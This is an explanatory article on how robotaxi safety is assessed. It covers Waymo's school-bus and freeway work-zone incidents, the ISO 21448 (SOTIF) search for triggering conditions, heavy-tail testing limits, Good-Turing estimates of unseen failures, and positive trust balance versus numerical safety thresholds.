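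The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that a Waymo had stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Here the software asked the right question and a person gave the wrong answer, so retraining the driving model on more buses would not have removed the error. (Human drivers did no better that morning. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that six vehicles in all passed the bus.)

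The third condition is especially hard to meet on a freeway. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 65 mph a car covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, so it would have to slow down or stop before an answer could help.

Koopman doubts that cars can meet the first condition reliably, because learned models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar input. He calls this "far from a solved problem" but gives no measurements of how often cars fail to ask for help. The January case shows only that a Waymo can ask at the right moment. In the Waymo lidar study described earlier, disagreement between detectors helped to find rare vehicles but mostly picked out ordinary ones. This is indirect evidence that a warning signal can exist but be imprecise.

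A warning signal also can't raise too many false alarms. Suppose a car needs help in one moment out of 100,000, and its software flags 99% of those moments and 0.1% of all others. Assistants would get about 100 unnecessary requests for every necessary one. Raising the threshold for requesting help would cut their workload but leave more cars acting on mistakes the software is confident about. Koopman therefore asks whether robotaxi companies can pay for enough assistants, including for a disaster in which many cars need help at once.

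### Incidents without exposure

Waymo has a reasonable defence. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries, and it restricted freeway driving in April and May, before the DMV's November order. It described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Its overall crash rate is also far below that of human drivers, and the recalls don't contradict this.

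None of the 24 work-zone entries in the spring and autumn counts caused an injury, but this is limited evidence about how dangerous such entries are. Even if the incidents were independent, zero injuries in 24 would be consistent with an injury risk of up to about 12% per incident. The real uncertainty is larger because several cars entered the same closures, so the incidents were not independent. A single entry that hits a road crew could also cause more harm than many minor crashes.

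The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are getting worse. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of known incidents also depends on who observes them. Every Austin school bus has a camera, but when a car drives into an empty work zone at night, the company may be the only witness.

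Comparing Waymos with human drivers around school buses has the same problem. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 3,500 times per half school year. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.7% of that, so Waymos broke the law less often than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo told a local news station its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. To calculate a failure rate, outsiders would need the exact number of encounters in each city before and after each software update, and every violation the company's own monitoring found.

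## ISO 21448: deciding when enough hazardous situations have been found

Waymo learned about many of its cars' weaknesses when the cars were already carrying passengers. Developers also search for such weaknesses before release, and must decide when they have found enough. The car industry's main guide to that decision is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because the specification has a gap or the sensors and algorithms cannot cope with the situation. For example, a detector that overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers call the field that ISO 21448 addresses SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". A forerunner of ISO 21448, ISO's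 *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), dealt mainly with driver assistance, whereas the 2022 standard also covers fully driverless cars and the remote staff who help them.

### Four areas

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the system.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
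| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

ISO suggests picturing the size of each area as the share of scenarios in it. When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. When engineers fix the system, or stop it from operating in that scenario, the scenario moves to Area 1. Developers can test everything in Area 2, but they can only estimate how much is left in Area 3.

### The search for triggering conditions

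A triggering condition is a combination of circumstances that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of an object that a detector misses. The condition includes the object and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

1. Specify what the system should do and where it may operate.
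2. Identify the hazards, rate how severe and how controllable they are, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Look for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that trigger them.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios and explore for unknown ones.
5. Evaluate the remaining risk, and release the system if it is acceptable.
6. Keep looking for problems during operation and feed them back into the cycle.

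If the risk is too high at any point, the engineers change the system and repeat the affected steps. They can improve a sensor or an algorithm, restrict where the system operates, or have it hand control to the driver.

The 2019 document works through an example with automatic emergency braking. A manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can may return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle, so the car brakes unnecessarily and the car behind may hit it. The engineers limit how hard or how long the system can brake, then test the known triggers again. All are resolved except a drinks can moving in front of the car, which the engineers accept because it is very unlikely.

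Finding triggers that nobody has listed is harder. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard lists factors to start from but gives no concrete method for discovering new ones, and it proposes one for lidar. Experts draw a diagram of suspected causes of missed objects, such as one vehicle hiding another, and the strength of each link is estimated from recorded data. A statistical test then picks out scenes whose results are improbable according to the diagram. The experts either attribute such a scene to chance or propose a new cause, such as dense traffic, and check whether adding it leaves fewer scenes unexplained.

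This gives the experts a short list of scenes to examine, but the list can include only scenes that were already recorded. The team had about 20,000 data instances, mostly from European motorways. A condition that affects one instance in 100,000 would have an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size.

Estimating the probability of a known triggering condition can also be difficult. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) points out that traffic records, weather data and road-maintenance reports were not designed for this, and that triggering conditions depend on one another. Heavy rain and worn lane markings, for example, may be dangerous together even if the system can handle each alone.

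### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Developers judge the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, defines this as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It can be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre, or a comparison. For example, engineers might accept an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of wind does.

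The 2019 document describes two principles for choosing a criterion. Under GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", a new system's total risk should not be significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems. The risk from one hazard may increase if the risks from others decrease enough to compensate. Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", developers weigh each reduction in risk against the sacrifice it requires.

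A criterion for harm can then become a target for testing. Suppose that traffic statistics justify at most one rear-end collision from needless braking in 10 million kilometres (the numbers here are invented). If another car is following closely 10% of the time, and its driver cannot stop in time in half of those cases, one needless braking in 20 causes a collision. The system may then brake needlessly at most once in 500,000 kilometres. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1.5 million kilometres without needless braking, while testing the collision rate directly would take 30 million kilometres without such a collision.

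In the 2019 document, a system that meets the target on average still fails if some specific scenario is systematically unacceptable, for example if a particular structure always makes the car brake excessively. Such a structure may barely affect the fleet's average, but it endangers anyone who drives past it every day.

For Area 3, however, the goal is only to make the area as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". Developers can use long road tests, fleet tests, random inputs and simulations, and they must justify the length of each. Only the stated objectives are binding, not the methods. Reviewers recommend acceptance if the tests were sufficient and revealed no behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If the tests revealed such behaviour, the developer can still obtain conditional acceptance with evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. This flexibility is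 sensible for a standard that covers very different systems, but it leaves developers without a common rule for when to stop searching.

### Why fixing failures one by one can stall

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, showed why a long search may accomplish very little. Suppose a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the testers meet only 1% of the kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

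A smaller example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A car has N types of failure, each with a rate of λ per mile, and its developers fix each type perfectly the first time it appears. A given type has a probability of e^(−λt) of not appearing in t miles, so the average failure rate left after t miles is

N × λ × e^(−λt).

The car starts with 1,000 failures per 100 million miles whether there are 10 types that each occur once per million miles or 10,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. After 5 million miles, the rate has fallen to about 6.7 with 10 types, but only to 995 with 10,000 types, although the developers have found and fixed about 50 of them. Reaching 6.7 with 10,000 types would take 5 billion miles.

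Most real systems probably have both common and rare failures. If 5 of the common types and 5,000 of the rare ones together produce the same starting failure rate, developers find about eight types in the first million miles and five in the fifth million. The failure rate halves quickly and then barely changes for hundreds of millions of miles. A developer who extrapolated from the early progress would be far too optimistic.

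Koopman concludes in a post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He argues that cars must also detect unfamiliar situations and cope with them. In the example with 10,000 types, a car that recognised 90% of these situations and stopped safely would immediately cut its failure rate to about a tenth. Fixing types one at a time would take 2.3 billion miles to achieve the same reduction. But such detection is unreliable, and stopping is not always safe.

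The argument is weaker if one fix solves several related failures. Suppose the 10,000 types form 100 families and fixing any one type fixes its whole family. After 5 million miles, the rate would be 607 per 100 million miles instead of 995. That is still far above 6.7, but the search is now making progress. The heading "Heavy Tail Distribution" in Koopman's slides is followed by a question mark, and the slides contain no measurement of how heavy the tail is in real traffic. Developers therefore need a way to tell from their own records which of the two cases applies.

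### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does this with a simple count:

rate of unseen types ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (miles driven).

The number of types seen exactly once can be used to estimate the combined rate of the types not yet seen. A type with rate λ has a probability of λt × e^(−λt) of appearing exactly once in t miles. Dividing by t gives λ × e^(−λt), which is the type's rate multiplied by the probability that it has not appeared. Adding this up over all types shows that the expected number of types seen once, divided by the miles, equals the expected combined rate of unseen types. The types can all have different rates, and the estimate does not require knowing how many types there are.

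The table gives averages for the two cars after 5 million miles.

| | 10 types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Types found | 9.9 | 50 |
| Types seen exactly once | 0.34 | 49.8 |
| Good-Turing estimate, per 100 million miles | 6.7 | 995 |
| True rate of unseen types, per 100 million miles | 6.7 | 995 |

Both cars started with the same failure rate, but their test records look very different. The testers have seen nearly every type of failure several times in the car with 10 types, while almost every failure in the car with 10,000 is still of a type they haven't seen before.

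The result of a single test will vary around these averages. With 10,000 types, the count of about 50 gives a 95% interval of roughly 720 to 1,280 failures per 100 million miles. With 10 types, there is a 71% chance that no type has appeared exactly once, which makes the estimate zero even though failures may remain. To confirm the low rate, a developer could keep the list of types unchanged and drive a further distance chosen in advance. If no new type appears in another 45 million miles, the rule of three puts the rate of unseen types below 6.7 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence.

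The estimate gives the combined rate of unseen types, but not how many there are. Ecologists use a formula called Chao's lower bound to estimate the minimum number of unseen species. If 50 types have appeared once and none twice, one version of the formula gives a minimum of 50 × 49/2, or 1,225 unseen types. The true number in the example is about 9,950, but even 1,225 is high enough to show developers that fixing the types one at a time will take a very long time.

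### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it applies only to more driving of the same kind. Five million miles in dry cities provide no information about failures on ice, and a software update can introduce new failures.

*The estimate depends on a clear rule for what counts as a new type.* Suppose a car fails in 20 work zones, each with a different layout of cones. If an engineer classifies all 20 failures as "work zone", that type has appeared 20 times and adds nothing to the estimate. If the engineer treats each layout as its own type, the same failures add 20. A company can thus lower its estimate by using broad categories. A good rule would group failures that the same fix should solve, and the developers should write the rule down before they see the results.

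*Fixes work.* The estimate excludes types the testers have already seen. In the example with 10 types, if one fix in five fails unnoticed, the car has about 205 failures per 100 million miles instead of 6.7, but the estimate for unseen types does not change. Waymo's fixes for school buses and freeway closures show that this concern is realistic.

Successful fixes also inflate the estimate. Once a fix works, the car no longer fails in that situation, so the failure type appears exactly once in the record. With 10 types, the estimate after 5 million miles would be about 200 per 100 million miles, roughly 30 times too high. To avoid this, developers need to keep counting how often the situation arises after the car has learned to handle it, for example by running the original software on new recordings and logging where it would have failed.

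The estimate also gives the same weight to a type of situation that leads to a scraped bumper as to one that kills a pedestrian. To account for harm, developers would have to count the dangerous types separately, which would leave fewer events to count.

### Stopping rules

A developer who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops when it looks good will tend to stop when it is low by chance. In the example with 10 types, there is a 20% chance that after 3 million miles no type has appeared exactly once. When that happens, the estimate is zero, but the true rate of unseen failures averages about 59 per 100 million miles.

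*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next item is of an unseen kind. The bound remains valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they stop. The ordinary Good-Turing estimate lacks this property because it assumes a sample size chosen in advance. The new method still requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so its guarantee does not extend to a new city or new software.

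Engineers have mostly applied Good-Turing to software testing. One testing method, fuzzing, looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares this to an ecologist recording species, with each new path through the software counting as a new species. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the probability that the next input will find a new path, and its inverse is the expected number of inputs until the next discovery. Böhme also tried estimating this number from how long the most recent discoveries took, but found the results unreliable.

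The probability of finding a new path through a program is an upper limit on the probability of finding a new vulnerability. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the Good-Turing estimate therefore bounds the chance of an error even when a test has found none. Car developers could apply this by counting types of traffic situation instead of types of failure. A car that has handled every familiar type safely could then fail only in an unfamiliar one, provided the types are narrow enough that one success predicts the next. Such types are difficult to define for real traffic, whereas a computer can check automatically whether a program path is new.

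*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to include situations that appear too rarely in a model's training data for the model to be reliable, as well as those that never appear. Developers can use it to decide how many examples each situation needs and when the system should give no answer. The paper applies the method to sensing on small devices. There seems to be no published use of Good-Turing on driving data, although companies with large fleets have the records to try it.

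### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 extends the search into normal operation, when the company monitors its vehicles for incidents. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, connects this monitoring to the developers' safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, for releasing the car. Developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the claims in that argument. If the argument relies on the car always stopping for school buses, a single violation would show a problem even if nobody was hurt.

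ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and what developers should do about the components after release. The United Nations approach to automated driving combines audits of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. All four frameworks include monitoring, but ISO 21448 is organised around scenarios, UL 4600 around the safety case, ISO/PAS 8800 around the AI component, and the United Nations approach around what a manufacturer must show an authority.

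### Positive trust balance or a numerical threshold

A common numerical threshold is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car causes less harm than a human driver. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept this as a goal but argue that developers cannot confirm it before release. They expect that road tests would have to cover billions of miles, and that repeating them before every software update would probably cost too much.

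They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical developer who runs 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of road data, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data. If there are 100 such kinds of event, about 37 of them are missing, and a car would meet one of the missing kinds about every 2.7 million miles. More simulation would not help, because the simulator lacks those events too. Koopman and Wagner make the same objection to SOTIF, arguing that if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous ones may cost more than any developer can afford.

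Their alternative, "positive trust balance", allows a release when the developer has good reason to expect acceptable safety but cannot yet prove it. It has four parts:

- as much testing and analysis before release as is reasonably practicable;
- rigorous engineering, including established standards for the conventional software;
- monitoring that leads to fixes after near misses, without waiting for crashes;
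- a safety culture that keeps the developer honest about all of this.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than deaths. Suppose a developer expects one death per 100 million miles and 1,000 near misses for each death. In 5 million miles, the fleet should have about 50 near misses. If it has 100, at least one of those estimates is clearly wrong. Deaths would be too rare to show this, since only 0.05 are expected over that distance.

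This approach relies on a company's culture and its commitment to fixing problems, which outsiders cannot easily check. The public also bears the risk while the developer learns. Koopman and Wagner warn developers not to release a poor system in the expectation that later updates will fix it. A company under commercial pressure could still do this and describe it as positive trust balance, whereas a numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret afterwards.

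Using a single number raises the question of which driver the car should be compared with, and when and where (Koopman, 2023, *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*). An average can also hide risk that falls mostly on one group. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Without the mileage in each district, these counts do not show whether the cars were more dangerous there, but a citywide average would hide any such difference.

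Positive trust balance seems the more realistic basis for a first release, because the evidence for a strict numerical threshold does not yet exist. The approach would be much more convincing if the developer published, before release, the expected rate of near misses, the Good-Turing estimate for unseen failures and the values at which it would take the cars off the road. Regulators could then check whether the developer kept its word.

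Those limits would still rest on assumptions. The ratio of near misses to deaths among human drivers may not hold for a car that brakes early for familiar hazards but not at all for an unfamiliar one. Koopman doubts that developers will soon find enough of the rare cases, and wrote in 2026 that robotaxis were "easily a decade away" from a level of remaining risk that people would accept, if they can reach it at all.
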